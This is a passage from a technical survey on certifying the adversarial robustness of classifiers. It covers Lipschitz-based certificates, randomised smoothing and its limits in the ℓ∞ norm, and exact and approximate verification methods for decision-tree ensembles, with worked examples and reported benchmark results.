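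Checking one case per pixel wastes time when most cases are easy, so FocusBranch can also start from a large focus set and divide it into smaller, overlapping ones. If at least two changed pixels come from {1, 3, 7, 8}, then the sets {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} cover all six pairs. Before the search, FocusBranch bounds a sample of cases of different sizes and levels, and uses the results to predict which plan will be fastest.

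Deng and colleagues tested FocusBranch on 11 MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks, leaving out images for which an attack had already found a counterexample. With five changed pixels and 30 minutes per image, FocusBranch proved 641 of 740 instances robust, compared with 375 for the best earlier verifier. Part of the advantage comes from processing cases in batches, which the earlier verifier can't do. On convolutional networks, batching accounts for most of the advantage, because FocusBranch usually made the same kind of split as the earlier verifier. With six changed pixels, the share of instances proved robust fell from 87% to 57%. The only CIFAR-10 test used ten images and three changed pixels, and FocusBranch proved robustness for four of the five instances that remained after the attacks.

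## Certificates from Lipschitz constants and from random noise

Relaxations and branch and bound track the values each neuron can take. Two other methods, both incomplete, instead derive a safe radius from a single number. One uses a limit on how steeply the margin can change, and the other uses the share of noisy copies of the input that receive the same prediction.

### Dividing the margin by a Lipschitz constant

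A function has Lipschitz constant L, for a given norm, if its values at any two inputs x and x′ differ by at most L·‖x − x′‖. If the margin has constant L, it stays positive at every point closer to x0 than

μ(x0)/L.

With several rival classes, the verifier computes this distance for each and keeps the smallest.

On the small network, no linear piece of the margin changes by more than 2r when each coordinate moves by at most r, and some can change by exactly 2r. The exact ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant is therefore 2, and the certificate at (0, 0) is 2.5/2 = 1.25, which equals the true robust radius r*.

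A large network has too many linear pieces to list, so verifiers usually bound each layer's Lipschitz constant separately and multiply the results. In the ℓ∞ norm, a layer's constant is the largest sum of absolute weights at any of its neurons. Both layers of the small network have constant 2 and ReLU has constant 1, so the product is 4 and the certified radius is only 0.625. Interval bounds gave the same radius because they also allow h1 and h2 to rise by 2r at once.

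In the ℓ2 norm, a layer's constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Both layers have spectral norm √2, so the product is 2 and the radius is 1.25. This time the product is exact, since (1.25, 0) is a counterexample at that distance. The first layer stretches all vectors equally, including those it maps to the direction in which the output layer is most sensitive.

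The check takes milliseconds per input, according to *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026), although rounding in the network can make certificates derived for exact arithmetic false. Power iteration, the usual way to compute the spectral norms, approaches the true value from below, so it can give a Lipschitz constant that is too small to be sound. Gram iteration avoids this problem because it approaches the true value from above.

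A global Lipschitz constant must bound the network's slope everywhere in the input space, including where it is steepest. At (−3, 0), both neurons of the small network are inactive and the margin is again 2.5, so the certificate is still 1.25, but the true robust radius is 2.75.

### Networks built to have constant 1

In ordinarily trained deep networks, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is usually far too large to be useful. Designers therefore build networks in which every layer has Lipschitz constant 1. For the ℓ2 norm, they mostly use orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, so the bound stays tight at any depth. They also replace ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, with activations such as the absolute value.

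The largest such network is LipNeXt (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). An ordinary gradient step would leave a matrix no longer orthogonal, so LipNeXt's optimiser instead multiplies the matrix by a near-rotation and resets it to the nearest orthogonal matrix once per epoch. Hu and colleagues also proved that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves lengths only if all it does is shift the image and perhaps flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one pixel and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices.

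With 512 million parameters and extra synthetic training images, LipNeXt classified 92.7% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Its certified accuracy was 81.7% at ℓ2 radius 36/255, 68.6% at 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. Hu and colleagues also trained two versions with two billion parameters each on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The version trained for radius 36/255 reached 41.2% certified accuracy at that radius, and the one trained for radius 1 reached 22.4%.

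### SortNet and the ℓ∞ norm

Ordinary layers work badly when the Lipschitz constant must be 1 in the ℓ∞ norm, because the absolute weights of each neuron can then add up to at most 1. Suppose a neuron should detect whether any of d on/off inputs is on. If it spreads its weight evenly, switching on one input raises its output by only 1/d. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proves that a similar limit applies to every non-constant function that depends only on how many inputs are on, including "or" and "and". For each such function, there is a dataset on which no network of ordinary layers with constant 1 can certify a radius above 1/(2d), whatever its size. A different kind of function with constant 1 could certify a radius of 1/2 on the same data.

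The maximum is one such function. It changes by at most ε when every input changes by at most ε, yet it rises by a full 1 when the first input switches on. SortNet, the architecture that Zhang and colleagues built on this observation, gives every neuron access to sorted values. A neuron adds its own offset to each input, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest and computes

w1·s1 + w2·s2 + … , with |w1| + |w2| + … ≤ 1.

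Sorting never increases the largest change, so the neuron has ℓ∞ constant 1. In the practical version, the weights shrink by a fixed factor ρ from each position to the next, so the neuron can be trained without sorting. The program drops each value with probability ρ and takes the maximum of the rest, which on average equals the weighted sum. With ρ = 1/2 and values 4, 2 and 1, the average and the weighted sum are both 2.625.

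SortNet's constant applies to each class score separately. One score may fall while another rises, so the certified radius is half the margin.

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, SortNet has a clean accuracy of 54.84%, an accuracy under PGD of 41.50% and a certified accuracy of 40.39%. Certifying the whole test set took eight seconds on one graphics card. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, no ReLU network exceeds 35.84% certified accuracy at that radius. At 2/255, however, the best ReLU network reaches 65.08% and SortNet 56.94%.

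The reversal comes from lower accuracy rather than loose certificates, because PGD alone already brings SortNet down to 57.83% at 2/255. Going from 8/255 to 2/255 raises the clean accuracy of the best ReLU network from 53.69% to 79.21%, while SortNet's rises only to 67.72%. The robustness requirement limits every model at the larger radius, but at the smaller one a more flexible model can do better. SortNet's fully connected architecture is the likely reason it can't, and Zhang and colleagues left a convolutional version, better suited to images, as an open problem.

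### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing places no demands on the network's design. It takes any base classifier f, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input, and defines a new classifier g that returns the class f is most likely to choose. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if f chooses class A with probability p > 1/2, then g returns A everywhere within ℓ2 distance

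R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The argument has four steps:

1. Fix a change δ. Moving the input by δ moves the centre of the noise by δ, and g still returns A if f chooses A with probability above 1/2 around the new centre.
2. All that is known about f is p. So consider every region of input space that has probability p under the original noise, and look for the one that loses the most when the centre moves.
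3. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about hypothesis tests, the worst region is a half-space with its flat edge at right angles to δ. The edge lies at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x.
4. The move brings the centre closer to that edge by ‖δ‖, so the probability of A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). This is above 1/2 exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and the radius is about 1.16. With p = 0.9, the radius would be 0.64. No formula that uses p alone can certify a larger radius, because the half-space classifier's output changes at any larger distance.

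Smoothing also gives a Lipschitz certificate. Cohen and colleagues cite a later result that Φ⁻¹(p), as a function of the input, has ℓ2 Lipschitz constant 1/σ for every base classifier, even a discontinuous one. The certified radius is therefore again a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant.

On the small network at (0, 0) with σ = 0.5, the prediction holds for about 99.4% of noisy copies, which gives a radius of 1.245. This is almost the base network's own ℓ2 radius of 1.25, because the nearest part of its decision boundary is a straight line. In general, the certificate does not apply to the base network, which could misclassify a point at distance 0.001 from x with almost no effect on the vote. Anyone who certifies g therefore has to deploy g as well, and take a vote for every prediction.

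### Sampling and the chance of a false certificate

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify n0 = 100 noisy copies and take the most common class, A, as a guess.
2. Classify n = 100,000 fresh copies and count how often A comes up. Reusing the first batch would bias the estimate towards whichever class had been lucky.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p that is wrong with probability at most α = 0.001.
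4. If the bound is above 1/2, return A and the radius the formula gives for it. Otherwise abstain.

If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies receive class A and σ = 0.5, the lower bound on p is about 0.989 and the radius falls from 1.163 to 1.145. The sample size also caps the radius. Even if every copy receives class A, the largest radius the procedure can certify is about 3.8σ with 100,000 copies and 3.2σ with 10,000.

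The failure probability applies to each input, so a run over 10,000 images may produce up to ten false certificates on average. Hu and colleagues consider this unacceptable where security is critical. They add that lowering α takes many more samples, which seems overstated. In the example above, cutting α to one in a million with the same samples reduces the radius only from 1.145 to about 1.135, and Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy depended little on α.

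Computing time is a stronger objection. Certifying one image took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Predicting a class without certifying a radius needs fewer noisy copies of the image. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, but the procedure abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can also force abstentions, even inside the certified radius, by moving an input to a point where the vote is nearly tied. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) speeds up certification almost tenfold by estimating the effect of the noise from a linear approximation of the network.

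### Removing the noise first

The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. A standard ImageNet input has 150,528 values, so at σ = 0.5 a typical noise vector has length 194, while the certified radius is around 1. A network trained only on clean images classifies such noisy images poorly. Cohen and colleagues trained their network on noisy images. More recent systems first denoise the input with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise.

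Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trained the classifier to tolerate the denoiser's mistakes. For each training image, they adjusted the noise so that the denoised image misled the classifier as much as possible, then trained on that denoised image. This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1 to 64%, compared with 59% when the training noise was drawn at random.

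A larger σ adds more noise, which allows larger radii but makes more images unrecognisable. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed classifier to choose σ for each input. The certificate is valid as long as σ stays constant around the input, so the final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii, and their failure probabilities add up. On CIFAR-10, certification took 22.58 seconds per image instead of 14.07.

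The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet in the ℓ2 norm.

| Radius | Cohen and colleagues | Hedayatnia and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 74% | 60.6% | – |
| 1.0 | 37% | 64% | 48.0% | 22.4% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 40% | 17.0% | – |
| 3.0 | 12% | 29% | – | – |
| Noisy copies per image | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | none |
| Guarantee | 99.9% per image | 99.9% per image | 99.9% per image | certain |

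Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 images, so their 64% has a margin of error of about nine points. Like Cohen and colleagues, they report results for the best σ at each radius, while Sun and colleagues use one system throughout. With σ fixed at 0.5, the off-the-shelf model that Sun and colleagues started from certifies 52.4% at radius 1 but nothing at radius 2.

Smoothing's lead over LipNeXt at radius 1 is far too large for sampling error to explain. Model size doesn't explain it either, since LipNeXt has two billion parameters, while the denoiser and classifier of Hedayatnia and colleagues have about 640 million together. But LipNeXt runs the network only once per image, while smoothing runs it thousands of times. On CIFAR-10, the two methods have similar results at small radii. LipNeXt certifies 68.6% at radius 0.28, and Hedayatnia and colleagues certify 69.6% at radius 0.25.

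### Why smoothing is weak in the ℓ∞ norm

For an input with d values, the corners of an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε lie at ℓ2 distance ε√d from its center, so a certified ℓ2 radius of R gives a certified ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. The ℓ2 radius of 1.16 from the example becomes an ℓ∞ radius of 5.3/255 on CIFAR-10 and less than 1/255 on ImageNet. Certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on ImageNet this way would take an ℓ2 radius of 12.2, four times the largest in the table.

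Other kinds of noise can't do much better than Gaussian noise. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) shows that no smoothing method that relies only on the probability of the correct class can certify useful accuracy at ℓ∞ radii much above 1/√d, and that Gaussian noise achieves the best possible dependence on d. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that to certify radius ε, the noise on almost every pixel must have a standard deviation that grows like ε√d. For ε = 8/255 on ImageNet, ε√d is about 12 times the full range from black to white.

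The theorems leave two ways to loosen this limit. One is for a certificate to use more information about the base classifier than one probability, which *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) analyses. The other is to use larger images, which Cohen and colleagues point out tolerate more noise. Averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels halves the noise, so an image with twice the height and width can take about twice the σ. The ℓ2 radius then doubles, but so does √d, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same.

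For now, Lipschitz networks are well ahead in the ℓ∞ norm. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. At an ℓ2 radius of 1.75, the system of Sun and colleagues certifies 8.83% of images, compared with 40.39% for SortNet at the ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

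## Verifying decision trees and tree ensembles

Most of the methods described so far depend on a model's output changing continuously with its input, but the output of a tree ensemble is constant within boxes and jumps at their borders. Gradient attacks such as PGD therefore don't work, and neither do Lipschitz certificates, since no finite constant limits how steeply the output can change. ReLU relaxations don't work either, because they rely on the bounding lines getting closer together as the input range narrows, while a jump stays the same size however narrow the range around the threshold. Randomised smoothing works, but it certifies the smoothed ensemble and not the original one.

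The boxes simplify verification in one respect, because a verifier only has to check one value for each box that the perturbation set touches. However, the number of boxes, which is small for a single tree, can become enormous when an ensemble has many trees.

### A single tree

Chen and colleagues give an exact algorithm for one tree. It finds the nearest leaf that has a different label:

1. Start at the root with a box that contains every input.
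2. At a node that tests whether feature t is at most η, pass the box to both children. Cut the left child's copy off at η in feature t, and start the right child's copy just above η.
3. At each leaf, work out how far each feature of the input must move to enter the leaf box. The move is zero if the value is already inside the leaf's interval, and otherwise it is the distance to the nearer end.
4. Take the largest of these moves, which is the ℓ∞ distance to the leaf.
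5. The robust radius r* is the smallest distance to any leaf with a different label.

Suppose a tree for loan applications first tests x1 ≤ 3. On the left it then tests x2 ≤ 5, and on the right x2 ≤ 2. For the input (2.5, 4), the algorithm finds:

| Leaf box | Label | Move in x1 | Move in x2 | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 ≤ 3, x2 ≤ 5 | approve | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 ≤ 3, x2 > 5 | reject | 0 | 1 | 1 |
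| x1 > 3, x2 ≤ 2 | reject | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| x1 > 3, x2 > 2 | approve | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The radius r* is 1. A smaller change can move the input to another leaf, but that leaf has the same label.

Writing out a full box for every leaf takes time proportional to the number of nodes times the number of features. The verifier can instead update only the interval of the tested feature and the largest change required in any feature so far, which never decreases on the way down the tree. This takes time linear in the number of nodes.

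### Two trees

With a second tree, the verifier also has to know which leaves an input can reach at the same time. Take a single feature x, an input of 0.4 and ε = 0.3, so that x may lie anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7. The ensemble adds up two trees:

- Tree A gives −1 if x ≤ 0.3, and +2 otherwise.
- Tree B gives +2 if x ≤ 0.6, and −1 otherwise.

The sum serves as the margin, and at the original input it is 4. Each tree has a reachable leaf worth −1, so adding the worst leaves separately gives a lower bound of −2, which proves nothing. But no x is both at most 0.3 and above 0.6. Only three combinations can occur:

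| Range of x | Tree A | Tree B | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.3 | −1 | +2 | 1 |
| above 0.3, up to 0.6 | +2 | +2 | 4 |
| above 0.6, up to 0.7 | +2 | −1 | 1 |

The true minimum is +1, so the ensemble is robust. Interval bounds failed on the small network for the same reason, because they let h1 and h2 both be 2.

Bounding each tree's output separately is a useful first check. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019) prove in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* that the resulting bounds are sound, and computing them requires visiting each leaf only once. If the bounds are inconclusive, the verifier has to rule out combinations of leaves that no single input can reach.

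### Why ensembles are hard

An ensemble of K trees with n leaves each has n^K combinations of leaves. *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) gives the example of an ensemble of ten trees with 64 leaves each, which is small by current standards but has about 10^18 combinations.

Many combinations are impossible, but no known method quickly finds the worst of the possible ones in every case. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, proved that deciding whether an ensemble's output can be positive is NP-complete. Like the proofs for ReLU networks, theirs starts from a 3-SAT formula. Each variable becomes a feature that counts as true when it is above 0.5, and each of the m clauses becomes a small tree that tests the clause's three variables. The one leaf where the clause is false has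 the value −m, and all the others have the value 1. An assignment that satisfies every clause gives a total of m, while any other gives at most −m + (m − 1) = −1.

The same construction works as a local robustness problem. If every feature of the original input is exactly 0.5, all variables are false, but the slightest increase in a feature makes its variable true. If the all-false assignment doesn't satisfy the formula, the ensemble predicts the negative class for this input and is robust there at any positive radius exactly when the formula has no solution. A small radius alone therefore doesn't make verification easy.

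Exact verification is hard only when there are both many trees and many features. Chen and colleagues show that for K trees with up to n leaves each and d features, it takes time on the order of n^K or (2Kn)^d, whichever is smaller. The second bound holds because the trees' thresholds cut each feature's range into at most about Kn intervals, which limits the number of boxes. With only two or three features, verification takes polynomial time however many trees there are. For an image model with 784 pixels and 200 trees, both bounds are too large to be useful in practice.

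### The mixed-integer encoding

Kantchelian and colleagues also gave the first exact method, which encodes the ensemble as a mixed-integer linear program. Each distinct test gets a binary variable p, equal to 1 if the altered input passes the test. Each leaf gets a variable between 0 and 1 that records whether the input reaches it. The constraints are as follows:

- Tests on the same feature must agree. An input with x ≤ 0.3 also has x ≤ 0.6, so the variable for the first test can't exceed the variable for the second.
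- The leaf variables of each tree add up to 1.
- At the root of each tree, the leaf variables on the "true" side add up to p. At a deeper node they add up to at most p, and those on the "false" side to at most 1 − p.
- The leaf values, weighted by the leaf variables, add up to a total with the wrong sign.

In the two-tree example, let pA and pB stand for the tests x ≤ 0.3 and x ≤ 0.6. Tree A outputs 2 − 3·pA and tree B outputs 3·pB − 1, so the margin is

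1 + 3(pB − pA).

Since pA ≤ pB, the margin is at least 1, and the solver finds the exact answer without branching. The encoding also does not use the bounds l and u, which greatly affected solving times for networks.

Deeper trees can make the first relaxation very loose. Suppose two trees both test x1 ≤ 0.5 and x2 ≤ 0.5. The first tree outputs −1 when the two answers agree and +2 when they differ, and the second does the opposite, so their sum is always 1. The relaxation allows both binary variables to equal 1/2, so each tree can put half its weight on each of its two −1 leaves. This gives a lower bound of −2, and the solver has to branch.

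The program can also search for the nearest counterexample instead of testing one radius. If the trees test a feature against k thresholds, the smallest change the feature needs depends only on which of the k + 1 intervals it ends up in. A weighted sum of the binary variables can therefore express the distance. Different weights give the ℓ0, ℓ1 or squared ℓ2 distance, while ℓ∞ needs one extra variable that is at least as large as the change in every feature.

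Kantchelian and colleagues used this method on classifiers that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s. Their boosted model had 1,000 trees of depth 4, and their random forest had 80 trees of depth up to 22. Both misclassified at most 0.25% of test images. Yet on 100 images that every model classified correctly, the two ensembles could be fooled with smaller changes than the other models under all four norms. The comparison with linear models is exact, but the neural network's distances came from an attack and are only upper bounds, so the network may be less robust than it appeared. The solver can also be slow, and was still branching after a day on a boosted model trained on its own counterexamples.

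Because exact solving can be slow, Kantchelian and colleagues also built a fast attack that needs no gradients and changes one feature at a time. At each step, it picks the change that moves the total furthest in the wrong direction. To find that change, it goes through each tree once and keeps only the paths an input could follow after one feature changes.

### Logical encodings and enumeration

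Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models*, translated the problem into logic for an SMT solver. Their tool, VeriGB, builds the formula from the leaves up:

1. For each leaf, it joins the tests on the path with "and", and adds that the tree's output equals the leaf's value.
2. For each tree, it joins its leaves' formulas with "or".
3. For the ensemble, it joins the trees' formulas with "and", and sets the total equal to the sum of the outputs.
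4. It adds that every feature lies within ε of its original value and that some other class scores higher.

As in the exact encodings of networks, the input is robust if no values satisfy the formula. In the two-tree example, the formula for tree A is "x ≤ 0.3 and a = −1, or x > 0.3 and a = 2". The solver rejects the combination a = −1 and b = −1 because x would have to be both at most 0.3 and above 0.6.

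VeriGB shortens the formula by omitting every leaf that no input in the perturbation set can reach. It also checks each rival class in a separate thread and stops all the threads when one finds a counterexample. Einziger and colleagues tested it on 200 MNIST training images, with a limit of ten minutes per image. The table shows the results when every pixel may change by one grey level out of 255.

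| Trees | Depth | Accuracy | Proved robust | Counterexample | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 94.4% | 39.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 8 | 96.4% | 53.5% | 40.5% | 6% |
| 100 | 8 | 97.0% | 29% | 29.5% | 41.5% |
| 100 | 10 | 97.3% | 15% | 25% | 60% |

The most accurate model could be robust on between 15% and 75% of the images. The verifier proved robustness for few of them because many checks timed out, not because it found many counterexamples. For the traffic-sign models, which have 43 classes, only about 1% of the checks timed out.

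Depth also seems to affect robustness. Among MNIST models with about 95.7% accuracy, VeriGB found counterexamples for 44% of images when the model had 100 trees of depth 4, and for 72.5% when it had 18 trees of depth 20. Few of these checks timed out, so timeouts don't explain the difference between these models.

Devos and colleagues also use an SMT solver, but divide the problem when the solver runs out of time. They split the input region at the threshold that makes the most leaves unreachable, then solve the two halves independently. This is the input splitting of branch and bound, except that the cuts are at thresholds from the trees. In the two-tree example, after a cut at 0.3, bounding each tree separately is enough to finish the proof. Tree A gives −1 and tree B gives +2 on the left, while tree A gives +2 and tree B gives at least −1 on the right, so the minimum sum is 1 in both halves.

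VoTE, a tool by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, lists all the combinations of leaves that can occur, without using a general-purpose solver. It follows the first tree down to a leaf, starts the second tree with that leaf's box, and continues until it has a leaf from every tree. Each test shrinks the box, and VoTE backtracks as soon as the box is empty. It then checks the total for each combination. For the two trees, this gives the three rows of the table above.

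This works well when the trees use the same few features, because most combinations then turn out to be contradictory early. For a vehicle collision model with six features and 25 trees of depth up to 20, VoTE checked 3,000 test inputs in 42 minutes. With the 784 pixels of MNIST, the trees share fewer features and the number of combinations grows very quickly. VoTE could list all the combinations over the whole input space for four trees of depth 10, but Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani stopped the run with five trees after 72 hours. To test robustness on larger MNIST models, they allowed changes only inside a 5 × 5 pixel window, which they moved across the image. Checking the whole test set then took 26 minutes for a boosted model with 300 trees of depth 5. Those proofs don't cover an adversary who changes distant pixels at the same time.

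### The clique method

Chen and colleagues recast the problem as one about graphs. Each leaf whose box intersects the perturbation set becomes a node, and an edge joins two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. A clique is a set of nodes in which every pair shares an edge. The smallest margin equals the smallest total value of any clique that contains one leaf from each tree.

This relies on a property of axis-aligned boxes: if every pair in a collection overlaps, all of them share a common point. In one dimension, every interval overlaps the one that starts furthest to the right, so they all contain the points just after its start. In higher dimensions, the same argument applies to each coordinate separately. Other shapes lack this property. Three discs, for example, can overlap in pairs without all sharing a point. An ℓ∞ ball is itself a box, so the common point can also be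 chosen inside the perturbation set.

For the two trees, the graph has four nodes and three edges, with no edge between the two −1 leaves. The three connected pairs of leaves have totals of 1, 4 and 1, so the smallest margin is 1.

Listing every clique takes exponential time in general. Chen and colleagues therefore merge the trees in stages, which gives a valid bound at each stage:

1. Divide the trees into small groups, for example pairs.
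2. In each group, list all the cliques with one leaf per tree. Replace each clique by a single new node, whose box is the overlap of the leaf boxes and whose value is the sum of the leaf values.
3. Add up the smallest value from each group. This is a lower bound on the margin, because it ignores only the conflicts between groups.
4. If the bound is not yet positive, treat each group as one large tree and return to the first step.

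Once all the trees are in one group, the bound is exact. A small extension of the example shows how it tightens. Add two more trees that test the same thresholds:

- Tree C gives 0 if x ≤ 0.3, and −2 otherwise.
- Tree D gives 0 if x ≤ 0.6, and +2 otherwise.

Without merging, the bound is the sum of the worst leaves, −1 − 1 − 2 + 0 = −4. Merging in pairs raises it to −1, because A + B has a minimum of 1 and C + D has a minimum of −2. Merging the two pairs gives the true minimum of 1. The bound of −1 was too low because C + D reaches its minimum between 0.3 and 0.6, where A + B is 4 rather than 1.

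Chen and colleagues also describe a way to use some of the edges between groups that takes less computation. They put the groups in a row and find the path with the smallest total, requiring overlap only between neighbours. Without any merging, this already gives −1 for the four trees. The path includes A's leaf for x ≤ 0.3 and C's leaf for x > 0.3. No input can reach both, but the method allows the combination because A and C aren't neighbours.

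With more than two classes, the verifier handles each rival class separately. It combines the trees of the correct class with those of the rival, negates the rival's leaf values and proceeds as before. The perturbation set can also be any other box. For example, to test whether changing a single pixel can change the prediction, the verifier can let that pixel take every legal value while the others stay fixed.

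Chen and colleagues compared their method with the mixed-integer encoding on gradient-boosted models for nine datasets. They scaled all features to between 0 and 1 and used a ten-step binary search to find the largest radius their method could prove. The table shows averages per input for ordinarily trained models.

| Dataset | Features | Trees | Exact r* | Clique bound | Exact time | Clique time |
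|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 10 | 4 | 0.210 | 0.208 | 0.012 s | 0.001 s |
| diabetes | 8 | 20 | 0.049 | 0.042 | 0.061 s | 0.018 s |
| ijcnn1 | 22 | 60 | 0.030 | 0.026 | 4.64 s | 0.101 s |
| covtype | 54 | 80 | 0.028 | 0.022 | 355 s | 3.39 s |
| webspam | 254 | 100 | 0.00076 | 0.0005 | 47.2 s | 0.404 s |
| MNIST | 784 | 200 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 367 s | 5.14 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 200 | 0.014 | 0.012 | 1,150 s | 11.8 s |
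| HIGGS | 28 | 300 | 0.0028 | 0.0022 | 68 min | 1.29 s |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 784 | 1,000 | 0.057 | 0.046 | 23.0 s | 0.585 s |

The clique method was between 3 and about 3,000 times faster than the exact solver, and its bounds reached 66% to 100% of the exact radius. Most averages cover 500 inputs, but the exact solver was so slow on four models that Chen and colleagues ran it on only 50, which makes the ratios for those models less certain. The relaxation above, which lets the solver's binary variables take fractional values, took almost as long as the exact solver on the larger models and proved only an eighth to a third of the exact radius.

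The MNIST model classified 98% of unaltered test images correctly, but its exact radii show that changing each pixel by less than three grey levels was enough, on average, to alter its prediction. Robust training raised the average radius to 0.264, or about 67 grey levels.

### Searching for the worst combination

The clique method has a weakness that its authors' own timings don't show. Each round of merging can take exponentially longer than the one before, so the method often stalls after a few rounds, and much of the merging does nothing for the bound. Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, replaced it with a search that works on the most damaging combinations first. Their tool, Veritas, uses the same graph but builds up cliques one leaf at a time:

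1. Start with no leaves chosen.
2. Score each partial choice. The score is the sum of the chosen leaf values plus, for every remaining tree, the lowest leaf value that still overlaps all the chosen leaves.
3. Take the partial choice with the lowest score and extend it with each overlapping leaf of the next tree.
4. Stop when the choice with the lowest score has a leaf from every tree.

This is the A* algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths. The score of a partial choice is never higher than the margin of any complete combination that extends it. So when a complete combination has the lowest score of all, its margin is the exact minimum.

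On the two trees, the search starts with a score of −2. If it chooses A's −1 leaf, it can then reach only B's +2 leaf, for a score of 1. If it chooses A's +2 leaf, it can still reach B's −1 leaf, and the score is again 1. One step therefore raises the bound from −2 to 1.

Veritas can stop at any time and return the lowest score on its list as a valid lower bound. To find counterexamples sooner, it can give less weight to the estimate for the remaining trees, which makes the search complete combinations faster. Each complete combination corresponds to actual inputs, so if its total is negative, any of those inputs inside the perturbation set is a counterexample. The clique method produces such an input only if it merges all the trees.

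Devos and colleagues tested Veritas and the clique method on an MNIST model with 50 trees of depth 5, allowing ten seconds per bound. Veritas ended with the tighter bound in all 12,600 cases, and in 59% of them it reached the clique method's best bound more than 1,000 times faster. But it proved a larger radius in only 15.5% of the searches, because only the sign of a bound matters when testing a radius. Perhaps more useful for local robustness, Veritas showed that its radius was the best possible in 99% of cases by finding a counterexample just beyond it.

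They also tested harder problems, in which the adversary could search more of the input space and the models had up to 500 trees of depth 8. Veritas solved three to five times as many of these exactly as the clique method did. Local robustness is one of the easier properties to verify for an ensemble, because inputs in a small perturbation set cannot reach most leaves.

### Passing a box through the trees

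Abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis, runs a program on a whole set of inputs at once. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021) describe how this works for trees in *Beyond Robustness*. At each node, the box of inputs goes left if it lies entirely at or below the threshold, right if it lies entirely above, and both ways if it straddles the threshold. The result is the set of labels that the tree can give anywhere in the box.

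For an ensemble that predicts by majority vote, the verifier counts the trees that can output only one label. If three of five trees can output only "approve", the ensemble approves every input in the box. If only two can, the verifier returns "unknown", even if the other three could never all output "reject" for the same input. The rule is sound and fast, but like separate bounds it does not account for which leaves can occur together. Calzavara and colleagues use it to find regions where an ensemble is stable independently of any test set.

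Silva, which Ranzato and Zanella published in 2020, is the best-known verifier for tree ensembles that uses abstract interpretation. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) points out that Silva has no formal limit on its running time and is not guaranteed to scale, because the problem is NP-hard. In that paper's tests, ensembles with a restricted structure were 10 to more than 400 times faster to verify than ordinary ones. Silva and Veritas have not been compared directly. Devos and colleagues left Silva and VoTE out of their experiments because neither tool estimates the distance to the nearest counterexample, and both had been used only at the smallest radius.

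### Other norms

The clique method depends on the perturbation set being a box, which is true only for the ℓ∞ norm. Suppose one leaf requires x1 > 0.8 and another requires x2 > 0.8, and the perturbation set is the ℓ1 ball of radius 1 around the origin. Each leaf box intersects the ball and the two boxes overlap, so the graph has an edge between them. But any input in both boxes has an ℓ1 norm above 1.6, so it lies outside the ball. The method can still give a sound bound by using the smallest box around the ball, but that box includes many inputs that the adversary can't use.

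The norm can even decide whether verification is hard at all. Take an ensemble of stumps, which are trees with a single test, and suppose that three of them each test a different feature. The margin is 6, and crossing the three thresholds has these effects:

| Feature | Change needed | Drop in margin |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| x2 | 0.3 | 3 |
| x3 | 0.4 | 5 |

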